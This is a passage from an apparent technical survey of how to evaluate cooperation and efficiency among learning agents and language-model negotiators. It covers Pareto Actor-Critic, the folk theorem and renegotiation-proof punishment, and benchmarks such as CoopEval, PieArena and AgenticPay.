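Baumann proposes that learning algorithms should converge to a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium whenever one exists. He considers this more realistic than requiring the equilibrium with the highest welfare, which agents may struggle to find if they have different notions of fairness. But Pareto efficiency is hard to turn into a reward. Rewarding agents with 1 for an efficient outcome and 0 for any other would give B and C the same reward, and it wouldn't show agents far from the frontier which way to move.

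Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by considering only no-conflict games, where all agents have the same set of most-preferred outcomes. Their example is a stag hunt:

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

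The game has two equilibria, one where both agents hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both agents do better in the first. But policies are close to random at the start of training. Against a partner that picks each action half the time, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.5. Agent 1 therefore shifts towards hare, which makes stag even less attractive to Agent 2, and the pair settles on both hunting hare, with payoffs (2, 2).

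In Pareto Actor-Critic, a critic, the part of the algorithm that predicts returns, estimates the value of every combination of actions. Each agent then evaluates each of its own actions as if the others will respond in the way that is best for that agent. Stag is now worth 4 and hare 3, regardless of what the partner has been doing, so both agents learn to hunt stag.

The assumption is safe only because the agents want the same outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that assumes its partner will do what is best for the agent expects the partner to cooperate, so it defects to earn 3 instead of 2. Two such agents both defect and earn 1 each. In Bach or Stravinsky, each friend would expect the other to give way, and they would go to different concerts. Christianos and colleagues leave games with conflicting interests to future work.

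In no-conflict games, the shared favourite gives every agent its highest possible return, so it also maximizes the sum. Success in these games therefore can't show whether Pareto efficiency is a better objective than the collective return. It shows that agents can fail to find an efficient outcome even when their goals agree. In the Climbing game, for example, two agents always receive the same reward:

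| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome has a reward of 11, but with a partner who acts at random, Agent 1 averages −6.3 from action A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Two established algorithms, MAA2C and MAPPO, settled on a worse outcome even though they were already trained on the collective reward. Pareto Actor-Critic reached the best outcome.

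Most of the paper's evidence comes from games with a shared reward. In one, two agents had to gather food together and received a penalty for failed attempts. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant, PACDCG, earned well above zero. Pareto Actor-Critic has to evaluate combinations of actions whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. PACDCG can handle more agents but requires a shared reward.

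Christianos and colleagues tested Pareto Actor-Critic with separate rewards on all 21 structurally distinct no-conflict games with two agents, two actions each and strict preferences. It solved every game in every run. But 15 of the games have only one equilibrium, and the simpler baselines consistently solved all but three, which are all similar to the stag hunt. The results are good evidence that the method can avoid the worse equilibrium in games like the stag hunt, but they provide little evidence about negotiation.

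### An outside agent that adds rewards

In Baumann's own experiments, a planner tries to raise total welfare by watching the learners' actions and giving them additional rewards or punishments. These don't count towards the total, so they can increase it only by changing what the learners do next.

The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. It assumes that each learner *i* will change its policy in the direction that most increases its own return, including the planner's payments, by a step of size η*ᵢ*. Baumann's rule changes the planner's policy in proportion to

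Σᵢ η*ᵢ* (∇ₚ∇ᵢ*V*ᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢ*V*,

where *V* is the total return without the payments and *V*ᵢᵖ is the return learner *i* gets from the payments. The term ∇ᵢ*V* is the direction in which a change to learner *i*'s policy would raise the total fastest. The term in brackets describes how changing the planner's policy would redirect the learner's next step. The planner thus adjusts its payments so that each learner's selfish step increases the total as much as possible.

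Baumann tested the rule in three games with two learners that initially cooperated with probability 0.25. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten training runs, after 4,000 episodes with the planner and after another 4,000 without it.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
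| After removing the planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Without the planner, cooperation lasted only in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium without payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had to stay, though its payments fell towards zero as it learned to punish rare defections instead of rewarding frequent cooperation. These results also depended on the planner knowing the learners' expected returns exactly. When it had to estimate them, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%.

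The Coin Game was harder. Two agents, red and blue, collect coins on a small grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by 2. If both take every coin, each averages 0. Over 250,000 episodes, the planner raised the total somewhat above 0, but the results varied widely between the five runs. The planner was maximizing the sum, and in one run a learner ended far below 0, worse off than if both had taken every coin. Baumann isn't sure why, but suggests that the planner may have rewarded or punished the learners for taking coins of any colour.

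### The product of returns in Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* scores groups of language-model agents by Nash welfare, which is the Nash product with every disagreement point set at 0. Each year, each of the seven countries earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A country's utility is its average points per year, and the benchmark reports the seventh root of the product of the seven utilities.

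The total would be a poor measure of this game because, once all countries have disbanded their units, the 34 supply centres yield 34 points a year however the countries divide them. The product of the countries' points does depend on the division. If the score is the seventh root of that product, it is 4.84 when six countries hold five centres each and one holds four, and 3.81 when one country holds 16 and the others hold three each. But the score would also be 3.81 if every country earned 3.81 points, which would leave more than a fifth of the available points unearned.

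The benchmark separately measures how much a player can gain by abandoning cooperation. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare of the tested models when playing with copies of itself. Yet a single player could exploit the others by switching to conquest after they had disarmed. The agents used prompts without additional training, so the experiments don't show what would happen if developers trained agents on Nash welfare.

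### Choosing an objective and reporting the returns

The collective return is a defensible objective when one principal owns all the agents and cares only about their combined result, as with a fleet of warehouse robots. It also suits agents whose principals measure returns in a shared unit, such as money, and can reliably compensate those who lose. Randomly assigned roles can justify it too, because each agent's expected return is then 6 from always choosing A and only 5.5 from always choosing B, but the roles must also rotate after deployment.

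For agents with separate principals and fixed roles, Pareto efficiency with a minimum return for each agent is the better objective. The minimum could be what the agent would get with no deal or under the policies that training is meant to replace. The developer still needs a formula for choosing among the remaining outcomes. The Nash product is a reasonable choice if the disagreement point is clear. If the roles differ greatly, the rescaling of rewards in *Fairness over Equality* is another option.

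Whatever the training objective, a collective return of 12 could mean individual returns of (6, 6), (10, 2) or (14, −2). An evaluator can't tell from the total who gained, whether anyone fell below the baseline or whether some agents gained by disabling others. Reporting each agent's average return helps, but averages across training runs can hide the same problem. If one run ends at (10, 2) and the next at (2, 10), both agents average 6, although neither run divided the gains evenly. Evaluators should therefore publish every agent's return in every run, or at least the lowest return in each run.

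## Testing in repeated games, where threats sustain efficiency

If two agents play the prisoner's dilemma many times and see each other's past moves, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other defects. Such threats can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but carrying them out usually hurts both players. An evaluator who applies the Pareto criterion round by round may therefore penalize the behaviour that keeps the pair at an efficient outcome.

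### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Rasmusen (1992) notes that its many versions depend on how one defines "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who value later payoffs less. Player *i*'s average payoff over infinitely many rounds is

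(1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ *u*ᵢ(*a*ₜ),

where δ is the discount factor and *a*ₜ is the combination of actions in round *t*. The factor 1 − δ ensures that a payoff of 2 in every round averages 2. One can also read δ as the probability that the game continues after each round.

For two players, the theorem applies to any pair of payoffs that they can reach, with lotteries if necessary, and that gives each more than its security level. If δ is close enough to 1, the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly these average payoffs. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its strategy alone after any history of play, including histories that the equilibrium never produces. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

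Fudenberg and Maskin's proof gives both players the same instructions:

1. Follow the agreed path of play as long as nobody has left it.
2. After a deviation, hold the other player's best possible payoff as low as you can for a fixed number of rounds.
3. If anyone deviates during the punishment, start it again.
4. Once the punishment is complete, return to the agreed path.

The punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but completing it must still be better for each player than getting its security level forever. Earlier proofs instead relied on threatening anyone who failed to punish with a longer punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this approach fails because punishing lowers the punisher's payoff more than the offender's. The threats would have to become more and more severe, which is impossible when distant losses count for little.

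With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the set of payoffs above the security levels have as many dimensions as there are players. The group can then reward those who carry out a punishment. The condition fails in a game where three players each choose one of two options and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0, but only by getting 0 themselves, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. A team of agents with a shared reward has the same problem, because nobody can punish one member without punishing the rest.

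### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. With discount factor δ, a player who keeps cooperating has a discounted average payoff of 2, while a player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, which averages 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. Below 1/2, no threat can sustain mutual cooperation, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than permanent defection.

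Threats can also sustain unequal outcomes. The Pareto frontier of average payoffs runs from (0, 3) through (2, 2) to (3, 0). Each player must get more than its security level of 1, so patient players can sustain every efficient outcome strictly between (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1).

For example, the players could use a public lottery under which both cooperate in 60% of rounds, and Player 1 cooperates while Player 2 defects in the other 40%. Their average payoffs are (1.2, 2.4). If any departure from this plan triggers permanent defection, Player 1 is willing to follow it when δ is at least 1/1.2, or about 0.83. More generally, if the worse-off player averages *v* under such a plan, δ must be at least 1/*v*. More patient players can therefore sustain more unequal divisions as well as cooperation.

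Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, whatever the discount factor. Repetition therefore makes efficiency possible, but doesn't guarantee it or determine how the players divide the gains.

An evaluator should also avoid announcing the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, no threat can deter defection in a known last round, so self-interested players defect there. Threats then can't deter defection in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of facing an "irrational" partner can restore cooperation in long finite games. But different kinds of irrationality can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

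### Why the criterion penalizes punishment

Suppose δ is 0.8 and Player 2 defects once. Two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter this, because each lowers Player 2's payoff by one unit, and the discounted loss of 0.8 + 0.64 exceeds the gain of 1. But both players would do better by resuming cooperation immediately. Player 1 therefore fails the move version of the criterion by punishing, and fails the acceptance version if it refuses Player 2's request to stop.

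An agent that never punishes avoids both failures, but its partner can defect in every round and leave it with 0. An agent that punishes but always stops on request can do nearly as badly. Its partner can defect, apologize, cooperate in the next round and then defect again. The payoffs then alternate between (0, 3) and (2, 2), for an average of about (1, 2.5) if the players are patient. This outcome is efficient, so the pair still passes the outcome version.

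### Threats that survive renegotiation

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that players who can talk are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts both of them. If they believe cooperation is possible, they can agree to forget the defection and start again. A player who expects this may not take the threat seriously.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no continuation it prescribes, after any history, is strictly better for both players than another. Cooperation backed by the threat of permanent mutual defection fails this test, because both players would prefer the continuation in which nobody has defected. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) addresses the same weakness in the usual proof of the folk theorem.

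Players can avoid the problem by making the offender compensate its partner. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while its partner defects, and both then return to cooperation. If the offender refuses to compensate its partner, it must do so in the next round instead. Defecting and refusing each gain the offender 1 now but lose it 2 in the next round, so the threat deters both when δ is at least 1/2.

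The partner earns 3 during the punishment instead of 2, so it has no reason to cancel it. With δ = 0.8, the offender averages 1.6 from the start of the punishment and its partner averages 2.2. This pair of payoffs is on the Pareto frontier, so the punishment is efficient. However, the partner defects against a cooperator during the punishment, which lowers the partner's behavioural score in M3-BENCH. An evaluator needs the earlier moves to tell whether the defection is compensation or exploitation.

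According to Farrell and Maskin, every payoff pair that the folk theorem supports in the prisoner's dilemma also survives renegotiation if the players are patient enough. Their general proof contained an error. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) corrected it in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* by slightly strengthening the sufficient conditions. The one-round compensation scheme doesn't depend on that proof, since its incentives can be checked directly.

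In other games, renegotiation restricts what threats can achieve, and so limits how unequally players can divide an efficient outcome. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that compete on price and could share a monopoly profit. To sustain the full profit, each firm must receive almost a third of it, because no credible punishment would deter a firm with a smaller share from deviating. When the firms choose quantities instead, each needs more than a ninth.

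In a variant of stone–scissors–paper, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same object. Taking turns to win would give each player an average of 1/2, but only the one-shot equilibrium, which gives each player 1/3, survives renegotiation. However, Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium when the players are patient enough.

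A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium can still be inefficient. Permanent defection qualifies because it prescribes the same continuation after every history, so the players never have a better one to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also rules out an equilibrium if, after some history, both players would do better in another weakly renegotiation-proof one, but some games have no equilibrium that meets this standard. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes treating renegotiation satisfactorily as a longstanding challenge. In a test of artificial agents, renegotiation-proofness is more useful for classifying threats than as a requirement for passing.

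### Mistaken punishment

These equilibria depend on players observing each other's moves correctly. Real agents may misread a message or mistake a partner's technical failure for defection. If two agents are playing tit-for-tat, one such error can lead the first to retaliate for a defection that never happened. The second then retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns to defect. Each averages about 1.5 instead of 2 until another error breaks the pattern.

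Suppose both players see the same record of each round, but it wrongly shows an act of cooperation as defection 5% of the time. For simplicity, assume that errors occur only while both are cooperating, and that the compensation scheme ignores rounds in which the record shows both players defecting. If δ is 0.99 and neither player ever intends to defect, the average payoffs per player are:

| Response to a recorded defection | Average payoff |
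|---|---|
| Permanent mutual defection | 1.09 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 1.84 |
| One round of compensation | 1.96 |

Permanent punishment destroys almost all the gains from cooperation because a false alarm eventually triggers it. With δ = 0.8, the loss is smaller and the average payoff is 1.72, because the players give less weight to later rounds. Patience helps sustain cooperation, but it also makes permanent punishment more harmful when there is noise.

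An evaluator can insert a false defection into the record and see whether the two agents return to cooperation. An agent that can't distinguish the error from a real defection isn't being uncooperative when it punishes, but one that never cooperates again loses much more than it needs to.

Noise also makes it harder to design learning algorithms that players would want to keep using. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) require the algorithms to be in equilibrium, so that no player gains by switching to a different one after a reasonable learning period. They prove that such algorithms, including ones that maximize the players' total payoff, exist for repeated games with perfect monitoring but don't always exist when monitoring is imperfect.

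### Computing a target and a threat

Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turn the folk theorem into a procedure for two players who care about their long-run average payoffs. When both can gain over their security levels, the procedure has four parts:

1. Compute each player's security level and the strategy its partner can use to hold it there.
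2. Use a bargaining solution to choose an efficient target that gives both players more than their security levels.
3. Find a repeating sequence of actions that averages the target payoffs.
4. Add a punishment long enough to make any deviation unprofitable.

The computation takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Researchers know of no polynomial-time method that finds a Nash equilibrium in every one-shot game.

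With security levels of 3 each, the Nash and egalitarian solutions for the two self-driving cars are both (4, 4), which the cars reach by taking turns on the motorway. A car that takes the motorway on its seafront day gets 3 instead of 2. Its partner can then take the motorway for two days, which gives the offender a total of 6 instead of the 8 from a full cycle. The offender therefore loses more from the punishment (2) than it gained by deviating (1). The punishment also lowers the partner's payoff to 3 a day, so both cars would prefer to drop this threat too.

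*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) extends the approach to games where actions also change the situation the players face, as when players move around a grid. Its algorithm searches for an approximation of the egalitarian outcome and supports it with threats where possible.

Threats can support many divisions, so the choice of target matters. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, describe another algorithm, Manipulator, which begins by proposing the plan that is best for its user among those that give the partner at least its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, that target is (2.5, 1) if its user is Player 1. Littman and Stone's procedure with an egalitarian target would choose (2, 2). Both targets are efficient, so an evaluator who uses either algorithm as a reference partner should disclose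 which division it proposes.

### Comparing mechanisms in CoopEval

*CoopEval* compares repetition with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile for self-interested language models. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers have an incentive to undercut each other. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximize its own points and paired all the models with one another.

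The table gives average payoffs across the four games, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
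| Reputation, basic | New partners, with a record of their past games | 0.32 | — |
| Reputation, extended | The same, plus records of those partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | — |
| Mediation | A third party that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on the players' actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. The benchmark comes with a proof that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all support any outcome that is better for every player than a one-shot equilibrium, though repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The measured gains from these mechanisms ranged from small to large. The theorem establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

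Mediation makes the threat a public rule. For example, a mediator can cooperate for everyone if all players delegate their moves to it. If anyone doesn't, it defects for those who did. The agents propose mediators and vote on them before playing. Because the mediator applies the rule automatically, the agents don't have to decide whether to carry out a punishment that would also lower their own payoffs.

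The improvement varied widely between games. Repetition achieved 77% of the possible improvement in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only 36% in the traveler's dilemma and 33% in the public goods game. Punishment is harder to target in the public goods game because defecting against one free-rider also hurts the third player.

Average payoffs can also hide who received the gains. Under contracts in the public goods game, the average payoff was 1.44, close to the 1.5 from full cooperation. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Claude's result varied greatly between the three repetitions, so it is weak evidence about the model, but it shows that payments can leave an agent worse off even when the group realizes nearly all the joint gains.

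Cooperation rose under selection because the simulation gave more weight to models that did well, reducing the share of weaker players such as GPT-4o. No model learned to cooperate. The result suggests that selection among these models favours cooperation once a mechanism is in place, but it doesn't show that the original mixed population would cooperate.

In the main repetition experiments, each round had an 80% stated chance of leading to another. The researchers also tried 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma and found little effect. All three values are above 1/2, the threshold below which threats can't sustain mutual cooperation between self-interested players, so this result doesn't show that future rounds don't affect the models' choices. A test at 30% would be more informative.

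### Scoring the whole policy

Two agents that cooperate in every round may have very different policies. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to test what they do after a deviation, even if no deviation occurs in self-play. The table assumes δ = 0.8 and a partner that defects once and then cooperates. It shows the undiscounted payoff lost through the agent's response, compared with an immediate return to mutual cooperation.

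| Agent's policy | Self-play payoffs | Cost of its response | Deters defection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2, 2 | None | No |
| Defects forever after a defection | 2, 2 | Partner loses 2 a round; agent gains 1 | Yes |
| Requires one round of compensation | 2, 2 | Partner loses 2 in total; agent gains 1 | Yes |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | Partner loses 2 a round; agent gains 1 | No |

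The permanent punisher appears to gain here only because the scripted partner keeps cooperating. If the partner defects in return, both get 1 a round, which is 1 less than each would get from mutual cooperation. An evaluator should therefore script several partners, including ones that defect once, defect repeatedly, retaliate, or ask to resume cooperation. The scripts should also test whether the agent accepts a proportionate punishment for its own defection.

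The report should state whether the agent made a threat, whether it carried the threat out, and when and why the punishment ended. It should give each player's payoff before, during and after the punishment. It should also include any case where the agent announced one response and used another, because a partner can't respond sensibly to a threat it doesn't understand.

A punishment shouldn't count as a failure to cooperate if it follows a real deviation and ends once it has removed the deviator's gain. With δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection are enough, so an agent that punishes for ten rounds makes both players worse off for eight rounds unnecessarily. The evaluator can count those eight rounds as avoidable shortfall. If an agent fails to deter repeated defection, the evaluator can report that separately as a vulnerability.

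An agent may use a threat to defend equal cooperation or, as extortion strategies do, to make its partner accept a lopsided division. The evaluator should therefore report what the partner must do to avoid punishment and what each player earns if the partner complies.

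## Measuring unrealized gains in multi-issue negotiation

Two parties negotiating over several issues rarely care about all of them equally. Each can concede an issue that matters less to it in return for one that matters more, and both can then do better than if they had compromised on everything. An evaluator who knows both sides' preferences can calculate how much of this joint gain a deal leaves unrealized.

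### A test with two issues

Suppose two research teams have to divide a year's computing time and laboratory space. Team 1 values all the computing time at 8 and all the space at 2, while Team 2 values them at 2 and 8. Half of a resource is worth half as much. If Team 1 gets a fraction *x* of the computing time and a fraction *y* of the space, the payoffs are

*u*₁ = 8*x* + 2*y* and *u*₂ = 2(1 − *x*) + 8(1 − *y*).

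The evaluator starts by listing the possible agreements. If the teams can either give a resource entirely to one of them or split it equally, there are nine:

| Computing time | Laboratory space | Team 1 | Team 2 | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Team 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | efficient |
| Team 1 | split | 9 | 4 | 13 | efficient |
| Team 1 | Team 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | efficient |
| split | Team 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | inefficient |
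| split | split | 5 | 5 | 10 | inefficient |
| split | Team 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 | efficient |
| Team 2 | Team 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | inefficient |
| Team 2 | split | 1 | 6 | 7 | inefficient |
| Team 2 | Team 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | efficient |

Splitting both resources gives each team 5, and trading them gives each team 8. The trade dominates all four inefficient agreements.

Comparing every pair of agreements is slow when there are many issues, since ten issues with three options each make 59,049 agreements. If payoffs add up across issues and both sides want more of everything, the evaluator can instead start by giving everything to Team 2, then transfer one issue at a time to Team 1. The issues are transferred in descending order of the ratio of Team 1's value to Team 2's. This ratio is 4 for computing time and 1/4 for space, so the payoffs go from (0, 10) to (8, 8) to (10, 0). The straight lines between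 these points form the frontier. With ten issues, the evaluator needs only 11 points.

If the university keeps both resources when the talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the even split realizes 10/16, or 62.5%, of the maximum joint surplus. If each team could instead rent facilities worth 4 to it, the even split would realize 2/8, or 25%. Five of the nine agreements would then leave at least one team worse off than no deal.

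Giving everything to Team 1 is efficient, but it also scores 62.5% with a disagreement point of (0, 0), so the test still needs a dominance check.

As a baseline, a pair that picked one of the nine agreements at random would average a total of 10, the same as a pair that always split everything equally.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran a similar test with two Llama models. In its standard version, each side values one of two issues twice as much as the other, and the sides favor different issues, so an even split realizes 75% of the maximum. When the agents negotiated in free dialogue, their completed deals averaged 75% with the smaller model and 76% with the larger one, so on average they gained almost nothing from trading. When the agents had to send offers in a fixed format, the averages rose to 76–78% for the smaller model and about 83% for the larger one.

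These averages don't prove that the agents split everything evenly, because random divisions would also average 75%. But the transcripts contain some direct evidence of roughly even splits. Albayaydh and Zhao read three of the smaller model's negotiations, which their software had recorded as failures, and found that two had ended in agreement. One agent got 60% of the first issue and 40% of the second in one deal, and 57% and 43% in the other.

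### Where else joint gains come from

Some issues involve no conflict. Suppose the teams must also choose a start date, and January is worth 3 to each while July is worth nothing. If each assumes that the other prefers July, they may compromise on April. If April is worth 1.5 to each, both end up 1.5 worse off than with January.

Money allows another kind of trade, in which one side pays the other to accept a worse term. Suppose a landlord gains $40 from each extra month of a lease, while the tenant loses $10, and the lease can run from 6 to 24 months. Each extra month adds $30 to the total, so the efficient lease lasts 24 months. If they settle on the midpoint, 15 months, they forgo $270. Moving to 24 months would cost the tenant $90 and earn the landlord $360, so a total rent reduction of between $90 and $360 would leave both better off. Likewise, in AgenticPay's contracts, the two sides'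 combined value is highest when each continuous term that affects it is set at one end of its range.

The parties can also trade because they hold different beliefs. *PieArena* (Zhu et al.) includes a scenario in which an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that thinks regulators will probably reject it. The inventor is more optimistic. Suppose the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the firm puts it at 20%. A $10 million bonus on approval is then worth an expected $6 million to the inventor and costs the firm an expected $2 million.

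This gain exists only relative to the parties' beliefs. If the true chance is 40%, the bonus transfers an average of $4 million and creates no value. An evaluator can score the deal by the parties' beliefs, which tests whether they recognized a trade that both would accept. But a high score then doesn't mean the deal made them better off in total.

### How people miss joint gains

Psychologists have found that people often miss such gains. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most negotiators expect the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. In the example, Team 1 would assume that Team 2 also values computing time at 8 and space at 2. Every division would then seem to give the teams a total of 10, so Team 1 would see no reason to look for a trade.

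Thompson and Hastie call this the fixed-sum error. They distinguish it from the incompatibility error, which is failing to notice that both sides want the same thing on an issue. The two errors appear to be unrelated, so a negotiator may handle one kind of issue well and the other badly. A test should therefore include issues that the parties can trade and at least one on which they agree.

Negotiators can correct these beliefs during the talks, and most of the learning happens in the first few minutes. Those who learned the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned them late. Many never realized they had completely compatible interests.

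*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments in which people with compatible interests could settle on terms worse for both than another available outcome. It concludes that such agreements are pervasive. People sometimes accept them even when they know that their interests match, so misjudging the other side can't be the whole explanation.

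Another possible cause is that people value agreement for its own sake. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* reports that people chose a disadvantageous option more often when it was labeled "Agreement" instead of "Option A". It also reports that a substantial proportion of people in a face-to-face negotiation accepted a deal worse than their best alternative. Individual differences such as personality appear to play a minimal role, according to Thompson's (1990) review of the field, *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, although she notes that the similarity of the people in these studies may have hidden their effect.

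### How much language models realize

Zhu and colleagues compared people and language models on the same job-offer case, in which a recruiter and a candidate negotiate pay, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. Each side knows only its own payoffs and outside option. Twenty-three pairs of business students realized 87.4% of the maximum joint surplus on average, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Each of 13 models negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times.

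GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, averaging between 94% and 96%. Six models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4%. Most of the 13 models had already passed a screening that included this same case, so they were a selected group, and the students all came from one school.

The researchers also gave each model scaffolding that tracked the state of the negotiation, inferred the other side's preferences and planned tactics. With this scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students. But these averages cover only deals that the software could verify, and the number of such deals sometimes fell. The last two columns below count every negotiation without a verifiable deal as zero.

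| Model | Verified deals: without → with scaffolding | Surplus in verified deals: without → with | All 20 negotiations, without | All 20 negotiations, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 → 19 | 96.0% → 97.0% | 91% | 92% |
| Grok 3 | 19 → 15 | 85.4% → 96.2% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 → 16 | 80.5% → 89.5% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 80.0% → 90.3% | 76% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 → 12 | 75.4% → 86.0% | 75% | 52% |

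When all 20 negotiations are counted, scaffolding clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5, made no difference to GPT-4.1 and hurt Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A score of zero may be too harsh, because a pair can agree on terms and then report them in the wrong format. In other *PieArena* scenarios, the Claude models often added explanations to otherwise correct reports, which made the reports invalid. An evaluator should separate these reporting errors from failures to agree.

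The percentages would also be easier to interpret next to a baseline. If settling every term at its midpoint realized 75% of the surplus in the job-offer case, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have gained almost nothing from trading.

Liu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in AgenticPay. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, ride-hailing, food delivery and apartment rental, and many involve several buyers, sellers or products. The agents have up to 20 rounds, and a deal requires both sides to propose the same contract. If the buyer's and seller's shares of the maximum surplus are *r*ᵇ and *r*ˢ, a valid deal in round *t* scores

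0.99^(*t*−1) × (20 + 320 *r*ᵇ*r*ˢ).

An efficient, even deal in the first round scores 100. Like the Nash ratio, the score depends on both the size of the gains and how evenly they are divided, so an efficient deal split 80–20 and an even deal that wastes a fifth of the surplus both score 71.

| Model | Negotiations that timed out | Average rounds | Score | Average share of maximum surplus, all tasks |
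|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 | 42.3 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 35.6 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 34.8 | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 3.2 | 25.1 | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 | 22.9 | 29% |

Few negotiations timed out, but some of the others probably ended in deals that left one side worse off than no deal, which the last column of the table counts as zero. Contracts that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed to realized 67% of the maximum surplus on average, and those of InternVL3-38B realized 57%. If timeouts were the only failures, the averages over all tasks would be about 67% and 52%, but they are 54% and 29%. The harmful deals probably account for most of the difference.

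Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements, 21.2% were close to the Pareto frontier, compared with 14.5% of GPT-5.4's. But about 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's near-frontier agreements were lopsided, compared with about 44% of GPT-5.4's. As a result, the share of agreements that were both close to the frontier and reasonably even was almost the same, at 8.5% and 8.1%. With at most 160 agreements per model, that gap is about one agreement.

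The best models in *PieArena* realized far more of the surplus than any model in *AgenticPay*. This may be partly because *AgenticPay*'s agents also have to interpret product images and often deal with several parties. But even in tasks with one buyer and one seller, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged only 58% of the maximum. The tasks differ too much to compare models reliably across the two benchmarks. Developers have since released newer models, so neither set of results shows the limit of what current agents can do.

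### Why agents miss gains

#### Preferences nobody asks about

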